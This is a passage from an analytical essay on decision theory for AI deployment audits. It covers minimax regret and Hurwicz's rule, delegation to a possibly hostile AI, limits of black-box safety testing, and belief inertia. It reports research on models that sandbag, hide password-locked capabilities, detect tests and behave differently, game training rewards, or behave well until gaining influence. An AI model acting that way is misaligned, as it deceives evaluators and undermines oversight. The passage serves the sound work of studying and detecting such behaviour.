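*Selecting the Best Arm in One-Shot Multi-Arm RCTs* (Joo, 2025) treats minimax regret as a game in which Nature picks the prior that makes regret hardest to avoid. The best reply has the same regret at every possibility to which that prior gives weight. Here Nature gives the 30% share a probability of about 66% and the 1% share the rest. The average is 20%, the prior at which a Bayesian with a clean result is indifferent between deploying and withholding. Joo's problem, choosing the best of several treatments after a trial, needs no coin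 because the measurements vary continuously. An audit that produced a graded score instead of a pass or fail would probably let the evaluator replace the coin with a cut-off.

An evaluator may not want to keep to such a plan. Lim and Park give the example of a regulator who publishes a rule for approving drugs and then rejects a drug that meets every condition. In the audit example, an evaluator who follows the plan made in advance deploys with probability 0.66 after a clean result. If the evaluator instead waits for the clean result and then applies the rule to the updated range of 0.2% to 7.9%, the probability is only 0.59. The plan made in advance gives more weight to the case where few models are unsafe, because a clean result is more likely in that case. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) defines one version of the rule for before the result is seen and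 another for after, and notes that such criteria do not generally agree.

Lim and Park suggest checking whether the least favourable prior, updated on the data, is a reasonable basis for the decision. Colleagues who find 20% absurdly high for this model would have no reason to accept the coin toss.

### When an option nobody wants changes the choice

The main objection to minimax regret is that adding an option can reverse the choice between two others, even if nobody would choose the new one. Halpern and Leung imagine a robot that falls downstairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. It has broken either one cupcake, which the client will tolerate, or ten, which the client won't. Continuing is worth 10,000 if one is broken and −10,000 if ten are. Going back is worth 0 either way, and opening the box to check is worth 5,001 or −4,999. The largest regret is 4,999 for checking and 10,000 for each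 alternative, so the robot checks. If it also had an option with twice the gains and losses of continuing, the largest regret would rise to 14,999 for checking and 20,000 for going back. It would be 20,000 for the new option and still 10,000 for continuing, so the robot would continue without checking.

The evaluator can run into the same problem. Suppose a research group asks the evaluator to hand over the model instead of auditing it. The research is worth 3 if the model is unsafe, because it may reveal how such models avoid detection, and −0.5 if the model is safe.

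| Plan | Value if 1% are unsafe | Value if 30% are unsafe | Largest regret without the offer | Largest regret with the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Deploy if clean | 0.95 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.05 |
| Accept the offer | −0.47 | 0.55 | – | 1.42 |

The evaluator declines the offer, but because it was made, they withhold a model they would otherwise have deployed after a clean result.

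Defenders of the rule reply that only certain new options can change the ranking of the others. By one of Halpern and Leung's axioms, adding an option doesn't change the ranking if, in each possible case, some existing option is at least as good. The research offer changes the ranking because it would be the best choice if 30% of models were unsafe, which raises the best achievable result in that case above 0. The offer is also less irrelevant than it looks, because an evaluator who may choose at random would accept it with a probability of about 43% and otherwise follow "deploy if clean".

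Another reply is that the worst-case rule (maximin) has a reversal of its own. Stoye (2011) derives the common decision criteria from a shared set of axioms and finds that the independence axiom separates minimax regret from maximin, which weakens that axiom.

Take the research group's offer as the third bet that the axiom mixes into both options. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the group gets the model or the evaluator carries out their own plan. If that plan is "deploy if clean", the mixture is worth 0.24 at 1% and 0.03 at 30%. If the plan is to withhold, the mixture is worth −0.23 at 1% and 0.28 at 30%. An evaluator using the worst-case rule preferred to withhold before the mixing but now prefers "deploy if clean", because the offer does well just when that plan does badly. Under minimax regret the preference stays the same. The offer adds the same amount to both options, so it cancels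 out, and the coin toss halves both regrets, to 0.25 for "deploy if clean" and 0.475 for withholding.

In *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (2011), Stoye goes further and treats sensitivity to extra options as the sign of ambiguity in a person's choices. This fits with *Weighted regret-based likelihood* (2013), which notes that if the set of priors has only one member, minimising regret is the same as maximising expected utility, and extra options stop mattering.

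These replies show that the rule is coherent, but it is still inconvenient to use. An evaluator can often add options, such as a staged or restricted release, so whoever draws up the list of options can influence the verdict. Agreeing on the list before the audit would limit that influence.

### Hurwicz's rule

Hurwicz proposed his rule in 1951 for people whose evidence is too sparse to support probabilities. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), he was chiefly interested in the wider class of rules that look only at an option's best and worst cases. His own rule gives each option the score

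H(a) = η × (worst-case value of a) + (1 − η) × (best-case value of a),

where η is a weight between 0 and 1 that expresses caution. Setting η to 1 gives the worst-case rule.

With the 80% audit, "deploy if clean" scores −0.5η + 0.95(1 − η) = 0.95 − 1.45η. Withholding scores 0, so the evaluator deploys after a clean result if η is below about 0.66. This threshold equals the coin-toss probability under minimax regret because both are the possible gain divided by the sum of the possible gain and loss.

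No evidence about the model determines η. *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory* argues that unequal weights are irrational. With equal weights, "deploy if clean" scores 0.225 and the evaluator deploys, as under minimax regret when randomising is not allowed. But a regulator who thinks the public deserves more protection than equal weights give will want a higher η, and the rule provides no basis for choosing between the two values.

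Rules of this kind also ignore everything between the best and worst cases. Hurwicz showed that they follow from conditions that seem harmless, such as that a plan's ranking should not depend on which possibility gets which score, or on whether one possibility is described as two. Suppose one plan scores 0, 0 and 1 in three possible cases and another scores 0, 1 and 1. The plans rank equally because their best and worst scores match, although the second plan is better in one case and equal in the others. The audit example avoids this problem because every prior from 1% to 30% gives both dispositions some probability, so improving how a plan handles either disposition raises both its best and its worst expected value.

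Giving weight to the best case can also make hedging unattractive. In the earlier example of an urn in which between 30% and 70% of the balls are red, with η at 0.4, a bet on either colour that pays 1 scores 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.54, while tossing a coin to choose the colour scores only 0.5.

| Property | Expected utility | Worst-case rule | Minimax regret | Hurwicz's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
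| Mixing in the same third bet never reverses a preference | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Adding an option never reverses a preference | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A hedge between two equally good bets is at least as good as either | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not always |

### Delegating to an AI that may be hostile

Fudenberg and Liang use Hurwicz's rule to study a *designer* who lets an AI choose which patients receive a risky treatment. A correct treatment is again worth 1, a wrong one −1 and no treatment 0. An aligned AI tries to maximise the designer's payoff, while a misaligned one tries to minimise it. The designer cannot tell which kind they have.

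The designer knows how often the treatment works in each broad group, such as an age band. They do not know how further details, such as scans or genetic markers, relate to success, so they cannot check the AI's choice of patients. But they can count how many patients it treats. The model runs in three steps:

1. The designer fixes the share of each group that the AI must treat and limits how informative its data may be.
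2. Nature determines how the data relate to success.
3. The AI, which knows this relationship, picks the patients.

In the best case the AI is aligned and Nature makes the data as useful as possible, while in the worst case both work against the designer. The *frontier* is the set of best-case and worst-case payoff pairs where the designer cannot raise one payoff without lowering the other.

Suppose the treatment works for 40% of patients. Treating everyone would be worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so without the AI the designer treats nobody. If the AI must treat exactly 40% of patients and may use any data, an aligned AI treats everyone who benefits, for a payoff of +0.4, while a misaligned one treats only patients who do not benefit, for −0.4.

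The limit on numbers prevents a larger loss. In the September 2025 version of Fudenberg and Liang's model, the AI reported how the data relate to success, and the designer checked only that the report agreed with the known overall rate of 40%. If the data separate the 40% of patients who benefit from the 60% who do not, a misaligned AI could report that treatment works for two thirds of the larger group and nobody in the smaller one. The report still implies an overall rate of 40%, so the designer believes it, treats the larger group and gets −0.6.

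| Controls on the AI | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Designer does not use the AI | 0 | 0 |
| AI's report must match the known 40% | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| AI must treat 40% of patients | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| AI must treat 10% of patients | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| AI must treat 10%, with restricted data | +0.1 | −0.03 |

### The price of protection

When the AI may use any data, every gain in the best case comes with an equal loss in the worst, because data that let an aligned AI pick out a patient who will certainly benefit also let a misaligned AI pick out one who certainly will not. Lowering the quota from 40% to 10% shrinks the gain and the loss equally, moving the designer along a straight line towards (0, 0). A designer with η below one half therefore chooses the full 40%, and one with η above one half does not use the AI.

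If a wrong treatment caused a loss of 20 instead of 1, using the AI would lose 20 units in the worst case for each unit it gained in the best case. The designer would then use the AI only if η were below 1/21, which is also the break-even probability in the audit example.

Restricting the data can increase the best-case gain relative to the worst-case loss. Suppose the designer allows only data that never identify a patient whose chance of benefiting is below one third. In the best case, the data identify 10% of patients who are certain to benefit, while the other 90% have a one-in-three chance, which keeps the overall rate at 40%. An aligned AI treats the 10% and gains 0.1. At worst, a misaligned AI treats patients with a one-in-three chance, losing 0.1 × (2/3 − 1/3), or about 0.03. The best-case gain is now three times the worst-case loss, so the designer would use the AI for any η below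 0.75.

Under Fudenberg and Liang's formulas, this restriction is best when η is 0.675. A designer with η below 0.3 would allow any data, and one with η above about 0.83 would not use the AI under any restriction. Between those values, the designer tightens the limit as η rises. The restriction still allows data that identify patients who will clearly benefit, because such data help an aligned AI more than a misaligned one. In groups where most patients benefit, the designer instead limits those data and allows data that clearly identify the patients who won't benefit.

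The AI is most useful in groups where the treatment works about half the time. Fudenberg and Liang's example has three age groups with success rates of 4/9, 7/10 and 1/10. The designer stops using the AI for the 1/10 group once η rises to about 0.56, for the 7/10 group at about 0.71 and for the 4/9 group at 0.9.

In the audit example, releasing the model at half scale after a clean result halves both the possible gain of 0.95 and the possible loss of 0.5, just as a lower quota does. Raising the detection rate to 90% improves the best case from 0.95 to 0.97 and the worst case from −0.5 to +0.1, so the evaluator no longer has to give up gains for protection and only has to pay for the better audit.

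The weak point in the argument for restricting data is that the designer must know how informative the data could be. To guarantee the one-in-three minimum, someone must show that no combination of the permitted details identifies patients with a lower chance of success, even though the designer does not know how those details relate to success. Fudenberg and Liang leave open how to derive such limits from actual data. A quota is easier to enforce because it requires only counting, but it does not change the terms of the trade-off.

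They also assume a single decision and an AI that is either wholly aligned or wholly hostile. Over repeated decisions, the designer could learn about the AI from the outcomes, at the risk of early harm. But a hostile AI that expected to have more influence later could behave well until then, and the designer would learn little from its record.

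## How far can tests speak for deployment?

The decision rules compared so far assume that the audit's detection rate is known, usually 80%. If an audit consists of random queries, its detection rate depends on how often an unsafe model misbehaves on test inputs. A model that misbehaves on 1% of them passes 300 independent queries with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the audit detects it 95% of the time. If the model misbehaves on only 1 in 10,000, the same audit detects it about 3% of the time.

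In the running example, a Bayesian with a 10% prior needs a detection rate above 55% to deploy after a clean result, and the worst-case evaluator needs about 88%. A test of 300 queries reaches the Bayesian's threshold only if an unsafe model misbehaves on at least 1 test input in 376, and the worst-case evaluator's only if it misbehaves on at least 1 in 140. Both evaluators therefore need to know roughly how often the behaviour occurs before they have seen it.

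### Behaviour that is rare in testing and common in use

Misbehaviour that is rare in tests would be less worrying if it were equally rare in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) considers models that misbehave more often in use than in tests. One of its examples is a self-driving car whose makers tested it on few snowy roads and whose owner lives where it snows all winter.

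Call an input a *trigger* if the unsafe model behaves differently on it from a safe one. Srivastava's first theorem uses these quantities:

- m is the number of test queries, which the evaluator draws at random.
- ε is the highest possible share of triggers among test inputs.
- δ is the lowest possible share of triggers among deployment inputs.
- L is the loss gap, the difference between the average loss on triggers and on other inputs, with losses on a scale from 0 to 1.

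The evaluator sees only the model's outputs and wants to estimate its average loss in deployment. Whatever method they use, their expected error on either the safe or the unsafe model is at least

(δL/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ.

The proof is a *two-point argument*, which compares one safe model with one unsafe model:

1. The models differ only on triggers, so a random query can tell them apart with probability at most ε.
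2. All m queries miss the triggers with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ, and both models then give the same results.
3. The models' average losses in deployment differ by at least δL.
4. With identical results, the evaluator can only guess which model they have. They guess wrong half the time, and a wrong guess puts the estimate off by at least half of δL. Multiplying the two halves gives the factor of one quarter.

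Suppose triggers make up 1 in 1,000 test inputs and half of deployment inputs, the loss gap is 1, and the true deployment loss is either 0 or 0.5. After 100 queries, by Srivastava's bound, the evaluator's error is at least 0.125 × 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.11. Averaging the two errors directly, without the guessing step, raises the bound to about 0.23. An evaluator who ran no tests and always answered 0.25 would be off by 0.25 in both cases, so the 100 queries barely help with this pair of models. With 3,000 queries, which have a 95% chance of including a trigger, Srivastava's bound falls to 0.006. Kraft's theorem gives a corresponding limit for whole sets of models.

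When an evaluator chooses each query in light of earlier answers, Srivastava's bound is (εL/4)(1 − mε), or about 0.0002 with the same numbers. It is this low because the proof makes triggers as rare in deployment as in testing. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (2026) proves a related limit for an auditor looking for one anomalous trigger among many candidates. The number of samples required grows in proportion to the number of candidates, even if the auditor adapts the search along the way.

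Srivastava's third result brings back the large gap. Under standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, some models are unsafe on every deployment input, yet no black-box evaluator with realistic computing power can distinguish them from safe models noticeably better than by guessing. This requires someone in the deployment environment to hold secret information that the evaluator lacks, which fits sabotage better than accidental flaws from training. Srivastava states that the theorems concern worst-case constructions and do not imply that typical trained models behave this way.

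### What access to the model's internals changes

An evaluator with access to a model's internals can use a *probe*, a classifier that reads the model's internal activity and reports whether an input is a trigger. Let γ be the share of triggers it catches plus the share of other inputs it correctly clears, minus 1, so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. Srivastava proves that the evaluator can estimate the deployment loss to within t, with probability at least 1 − η, from

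18/(γ²t²) × ln(12/η)

deployment inputs and as many test inputs. The rarity of triggers in testing no longer matters. If the probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, about 15,400 of each are enough for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence.

However, the evaluator has to know how accurate the probe is, which is again the problem of the unknown detection rate. They also need deployment inputs, which Srivastava's black-box evaluator does not have. With those inputs, a black-box evaluator could average the observed losses. Hoeffding's inequality, which Srivastava uses for the probe, implies that 185 inputs would give the same precision. Much of the probe's advantage therefore comes from the deployment data. A probe is more useful when the harm is hard to see in the output, or when the model would behave differently if it recognised a replayed input.

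*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves a similar threshold for *calibration*, the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Poor calibration is undetectable until the number of queries times the model's error rate reaches about 1. Access to the model's internals helps only if it narrows the possibilities to a small family of error patterns.

*When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) shows the value of realistic test conditions, using models that replace experiments in the search for new designs. Two of these models had similar failure rates in a conventional audit (24.7% and 25.2%), but in use one never failed and the other always did. The audit had sampled ordinary data, while the design process acts on the candidates the model selects. About 300 audit rounds that reproduced this process would be enough to certify a failure rate of at most 1%.

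### When a clean red-team result is informative

Kaur asks how far a red-team result of zero harms should change an evaluator's mind. Suppose the harm rate on the test prompts is either p or some fraction r of p, such as half. A clean run of n independent prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ.

Suppose the evaluator needs Λ to be at most τ and can run at most N prompts. By Kaur's theorems, a clean run can achieve this only if the harm rate p is above roughly −ln τ / (N(1 − r)). With 100,000 prompts and r at one half, a clean run can halve the odds only if the harm rate is at least 1 in 72,000. Below that rate, the evaluator needs other evidence.

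In the running example, deployment requires the odds of "unsafe" to fall to 45% of their starting value with a 10% prior, and to about 12% with a 30% prior. If a sound model still does harm at half the rate of an unsafe one, Kaur's formula gives these requirements:

| Harm rate of an unsafe model | Clean prompts needed, 10% prior | Clean prompts needed, 30% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 159 | 427 |
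| 1 in 1,000 | 1,596 | 4,294 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 16,000 | about 43,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 160,000 | about 430,000 |

The eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed have between 250 and 2,100 prompts. In the first row, all are large enough for the evaluator with the 10% prior, but only about half are for the worst-case evaluator, who uses the 30% prior. In the other rows, none is large enough for the worst-case evaluator. Kaur uses the same arithmetic to defend benchmarks against people who call them worthless. When the higher harm rate is 1%, a clean run on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, cuts the odds of that rate by a factor of about 14. A run with one harmful answer would still favour the lower rate, because about five would be expected at the higher one.

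These figures assume independent prompts. If a benchmark contains 25 variants of each template, and results for variants of the same template have a correlation of 0.1, its 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. If an expert makes a hundred attempts, adapting each to the previous reply, the whole sequence counts as one trial.

A failed red-team campaign is evidence of safety only if the campaign elicits harm more often from unsafe models than from acceptable ones. If it elicits harm from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failure cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If it elicits harm from 90% of both, a failure leaves those odds unchanged, despite the high success rate against unsafe models.

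Kaur's theorems concern harm on the test prompts. A test that finds no harm sets no upper limit on harm in deployment unless we assume some connection between the two. Conservative Bayesian inference needs the same assumption. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This comparison covers only ordinary use, and the benchmarks may be closer to what real attackers send.

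### Dispositions that act alike under test

Testing with more prompts cannot help if a dangerous disposition behaves the same as a safe one in every situation the evaluator can create. Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that two such dispositions give every test result the same probability, so no analysis of the results can tell them apart. In the running example, an unsafe model with such a disposition would have the same evidence distribution as the sound model, so the detection rate would be zero.

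The theorem follows almost immediately from its assumptions, one of which is that such a pair of dispositions exists. It is useful because it shows that, to pass tests, an unsafe model needs only some cue that tends to accompany them. Santos-Grueiro imagines an agent crossing a bridge over lava. All 1,000 test layouts have guardrails, but only half of the layouts in deployment do. One agent avoids lava everywhere, another relies on the rails and falls in without them, and a third takes a dangerous shortcut whenever the rails are missing. All three can pass every test, so the evaluator cannot tell the clumsy second agent from the calculating third, and either could be disastrous in deployment.

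Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much behaviour can change between testing and deployment. Let I be the information, in natural units (nats), that the model's observations carry about whether it is in a test. If tests and deployment are equally likely beforehand, the probability of any behaviour can differ between them by at most √(2I). A cue that lets the model guess correctly 55% of the time gives an I of about 0.005, so the difference is at most 10 percentage points. If the model can guess correctly 90% of the time, the limit is 86 points. Making tests harder to recognise therefore makes them more informative, but even the 10-point limit would allow a model that never misbehaved in tests to misbehave in one use out of ten.

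### The sandbagging games

*Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance on a test, which could hide a dangerous capability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic measured how well people can detect it. A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed unless the input contained a hidden password, and the other three were benign. The red team also gave some models of both kinds harmless quirks, such as double negatives or sudden changes of language, to mislead the auditors.

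A blue team of three or four people then judged each model without knowing how the red team had trained it. In the first phase they had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and probe the models' internal activity. In the second they had 80 more person-hours and could also train the models. To win, they had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each benign model, and give readable evidence for every accusation.

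| Model | Truth | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on one set of hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, they wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was a sandbagger. They were right about Oak partly by luck, since they were most suspicious of its results on a reasoning test where it was performing at full ability. Yew was a copy of the small model the team used as a trusted reference, with extra layers that only made it look larger.

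Training worked better than the other methods. A single correct demonstration of a task restored both sandbaggers' full performance on that task, although the blue team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking tasks. But the same training sometimes improved benign models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out that evaluators can use this training to remove sandbagging without knowing whether it is there. Outside testers often lack the access they need to train the model, and a perfect answer to an open-ended task can be hard to demonstrate.

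The running example assumes that an audit never flags a sound model. This seems optimistic, because the blue team flagged all three benign models in the first phase of the games. Suppose the 80% audit also flags a share f of sound models. With a 10% prior, "deploy if clean" is worth 0.9(1 − f) − 0.4, which is negative once f exceeds 56%. The worst-case evaluator with the 90% audit goes back to withholding every model once f exceeds 14%.

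Taylor and colleagues had only one blue team and ten models, five of them from an easier trial game, so they decline to estimate detection rates. The red team also directly trained models to underperform. This may make their sandbagging harder to find than sandbagging that a model reasons its way into, because such reasoning can leave traces. But models with their own motives might resist the training that worked on these two.

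### Later attempts at detection

Researchers have since tried other methods, with results that depend heavily on the kind of sandbagging. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes a statistical check that compares a model's pattern of answers with those of 171 genuine models, and wrongly flags 10% of genuine models. In one set of runs, it caught 10 of 11 models that underperformed selectively but only 2 of 11 that underperformed across the board, presumably because uniform underperformance looks like ordinary weakness. With a 10% prior and these rates, deploying after a clean check is worth about +0.63 if all sandbaggers are selective and −0.83 if none are. A Bayesian would deploy if they thought more than about 57% of sandbaggers were selective. A worst-case evaluator who could not rule out either kind would have to use the lower detection rate.

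In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Cedar and Oak again, using an add-on they had trained to make models describe their own hidden behaviours. The two models reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for models with other hidden behaviours. One such response would raise a 10% prior probability of sandbagging to only 19%. The add-on did not identify what either model was doing.

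Shenoy and colleagues also tested the add-on on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models that have known hidden behaviours and were trained not to confess them. These models are the kind of positive control that Kaur recommends. An automated investigator with the add-on identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. If 59% were the detection rate and there were no false alarms, the result would just satisfy the Bayesian with a 10% prior. But the scoring was generous, since the investigator succeeded if any of ten guesses was right. It is also unclear whether behaviours that arise by accident are easier or harder to find than those that researchers put in on purpose.

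Direct questioning also raises false alarms. In *Did you lie?* (2026), the unmodified model that the red team had turned into Cedar and Oak wrongly admitted to sandbagging on 3 of 11 yes-or-no questions. A smaller model from the same family made the same error on 6, while three other ordinary models never did.

### What each evaluator may conclude

The theorems prove that models which defeat black-box tests are possible, but a Bayesian can accept this and still think such models are rare. Suppose a share w of unsafe models would behave perfectly in any test, and the audit catches 80% of the rest. The overall detection rate is then 0.8(1 − w). With a 10% prior that the model is unsafe, a Bayesian deploys after a clean result if they believe w is below about 31%.

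The worst-case evaluator with the 90% audit has to rule out any w above about 2%. If they cannot rule out that every unsafe model would pass, a clean result leaves their range at 1% to 30% and they withhold the model. More queries of the same kind would not help, because the evaluator needs either a reason to narrow the range of w or evidence from outside the audit that the model has less than a 4.8% chance of being unsafe.

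An evaluator can learn something about w by checking whether models recognise tests. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the internal activity of all six models studied differed between test and deployment prompts. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. But a model can also suspect a test when there is none. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models still put a probability of 15% to 55% on being in an evaluation after being told in their instructions that they were in deployment. Under Santos-Grueiro's bound, suspicion gives a model no basis for behaving differently in tests and deployment if it is equally common in both.

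The relevant measurement is therefore the difference between testing and deployment. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often Beam mentions being in a test during safety evaluations and in real traffic. The rates were similar except on tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The report cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

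A model that recognises a test may not behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only 5 of 25 models had compliance rates that differed by more than 1% between the two settings. It also cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found little connection between a model's remarks about being in a test and its behaviour. These findings are evidence for a low w in current models, though a small average difference could hide rare and serious exceptions. Recognition can also make a model look worse than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it infers that its actions have no consequences.

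The most direct evidence would be a record of how well tests have predicted behaviour after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, began such a record at OpenAI. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. After release, they did the same count on real traffic. Because the test inputs come from actual use, triggers should be about as common in the test as in deployment, which removes the gap behind Srivastava's first bound. The new model also suspected it was being tested about as often in the simulation as in real use, and much less often than in traditional evaluations.

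Across GPT-5-series releases, most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time in the categories that could be compared, against 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that had appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to reduce.

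This record covers only misbehaviour common enough to be counted. The study set its threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 3 cases in 100,000. An evaluator who is worried about something rarer, or about a model that waits for an opportunity no past conversation offered, would have to base their estimate of w on how training could have produced such a model.

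## Can evidence change a cautious evaluator's verdict?

A worst-case evaluator can trust an audit completely and still find that its result changes nothing. How good the audit must be depends on the top of the evaluator's range of priors. If that upper limit is P and the detection rate is d, deploying after a clean result has a worst-case value of (1 − P) − 20(1 − d)P. This is positive when

1 − d < (1 − P)/(20P).

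| Upper limit of the range | Detection rate must exceed | Clean queries needed if unsafe models misbehave on 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 88% | 214 |
| 90% | 99.4% | 517 |
| 99% | 99.95% | 756 |
| 100% | Impossible | Impossible |

Raising the limit on the prior probability of misbehaviour from 30% to 99% requires about three and a half times as many independent queries, which an evaluator can often run. If the limit is 100%, as under pure maximin, no number of queries can change the verdict.

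### Belief inertia

Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. After a clean result from the 80% audit, a prior probability p that the model is unsafe becomes 0.2p/(1 − 0.8p). A prior of 0% stays at 0%, 100% stays at 100%, and every figure in between is the posterior of some prior, so a range from 0% to 100% doesn't move. The same is true if the range excludes its two end points. Even after ten independent clean audits, a prior of 99.99999% would still be at about 50%. An exposure does change the range, since only unsafe models produce one, so this evaluator can learn from audits only that a model is unsafe.

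In *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017), Gong and Meng prove that if the priors range from 0% to 100%, updating each one cannot narrow that range after any observation that all the priors allow. In the running example, Dempster's rule, another way of updating, narrows the range to 0–20% after a clean result, because it treats the audit's 20% chance of missing an unsafe model as a limit on the chance that the model is unsafe. That range could falsely reassure a cautious evaluator, because if 90% of models were unsafe, 64% of those that passed would be unsafe too.

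Inertia can also affect ranges that stop well short of 0 and 1. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* considers a coin of unknown bias and a person whose set contains every prior consistent with the evidence. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, this person's range for the next toss still runs from 0 to 1, because the tosses hardly change the predictions of some priors. The philosopher James M. Joyce accepts this result because, in his view, someone who knows nothing about the coin also has no settled view of what the tosses would show.

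Joyce mentions a possible repair, which is to keep only priors whose initial probability of heads is moderate, say between 10% and 90%. Vallinder proves that the range will still never become narrower than those limits. A Beta(3300, 450) prior starts at 88% and is still at 80% after the 1,000 tosses, and some other permitted prior ends at any other figure between 10% and 90%. The person also has to limit how stubborn a prior may be. If the two parameters can add up to at most 20, the same tosses narrow the range to between 49.2% and 50.8%. (Vallinder suggests limiting the ratio of the parameters instead, but this restricts only the average, so the theorem still applies.)

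Vallinder's broader objection is to the principle that a set should contain every prior compatible with the evidence. Before any evidence arrives, this principle requires the probability of almost every uncertain claim to range from 0 to 1, and the range stays that wide unless the evidence logically settles the claim. Passing tests never logically proves that a model is sound, so it would not narrow the range. People who hold the principle can avoid this result only by excluding priors that the evidence permits, which means going beyond the evidence, as they accuse Bayesians of doing.

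### Replies to belief inertia

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the statistician Peter Walley did not see this as a problem, because someone who claims nothing beforehand should expect to conclude nothing afterwards. Someone who claims almost nothing can still reach reasonable conclusions, and the evaluator with a limit of 99% is in that position. Rinard argues that a range of 0 to 1 is never a legitimate state of belief.

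Another proposal is to discard any prior that gave the observation too low a probability. Suppose an evaluator whose priors range from 0% to 100% drops every prior that gave the result less than a 50% chance. A clean result then eliminates priors above 62.5% and leaves a highest posterior of 25%. A second independent clean result lowers this to 6.25%, so the evaluator withholds the model. But if the evaluator treats the two audits as one observation, the rule eliminates priors above 52% and leaves a highest posterior of 4.2%, so the evaluator deploys it. Vallinder similarly objects that the order of the evidence can matter, and adds that the rule may eliminate every prior.

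Each prior in the set can also have a weight that reflects how well the evidence supports it. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) adds confidences about which priors best describe the process. This removes inertia at the highest level, though the result relies on a conjecture. An evaluator who uses weights still has to decide how low a prior's weight must be before that prior can be ignored.

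Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, points out another problem with inertia. A person's beliefs may depend on whether they thought of a possibility before or after getting the evidence. Two evaluators with the same clean result could then disagree only because one added a danger to the threat model before the audit and the other added it afterwards.

Walley's reply is the most practical for a safety evaluator. An audit can revise a starting limit of 90% or 99%, but the limit itself has to come from elsewhere, such as the record of comparable models. Conservative Bayesian inference similarly starts from a prior confidence that the evaluator can defend.

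### When every result widens the range

Even when a set of priors is narrow, the range of probabilities can sometimes widen whatever the evaluator observes, which statisticians call *dilation*. Grünwald and Halpern (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, repeat an example of Walley's in which someone tosses a fair coin twice, and the second toss may depend on the first in any way, such as always matching it or always differing from it. The chance that the second toss lands heads is one half before you see the first toss, but could be anything from 0 to 1 afterwards.

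The same thing can happen in an evaluation. Suppose a reliable registry shows that exactly 4% of models of some kind are unsafe, and that half of all models of that kind say during testing that they are being tested. Nobody knows whether unsafe models say this more or less often than safe ones. Let t be the share of unsafe models that say it.

| Probability that the model is unsafe | t = 0 | t = ½ | t = 1 |
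|---|---|---|---|
| If it makes the remark | 0% | 4% | 8% |
| If it doesn't | 8% | 4% | 0% |

Before reading the test log, the evaluator puts the risk at 4%, just below the break-even point of 4.8%, and would deploy the model for an expected value of 0.16. After reading it, they update every prior, and their estimates of the risk range from 0% to 8% whether or not the model made the remark. In the worst case, 8%, deployment has an expected value of −0.68, so they withhold the model.

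The philosopher Roger White objects that if you know your range will be 0% to 8% tomorrow whatever you learn, it should be 0% to 8% today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the two possible later states of belief differ even though their ranges match. The 8% figure comes from t = 1 after a remark and from t = 0 after no remark. No single value of t makes both results alarming, and the two posteriors average 4% for every value of t.

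### Two games against a bookmaker

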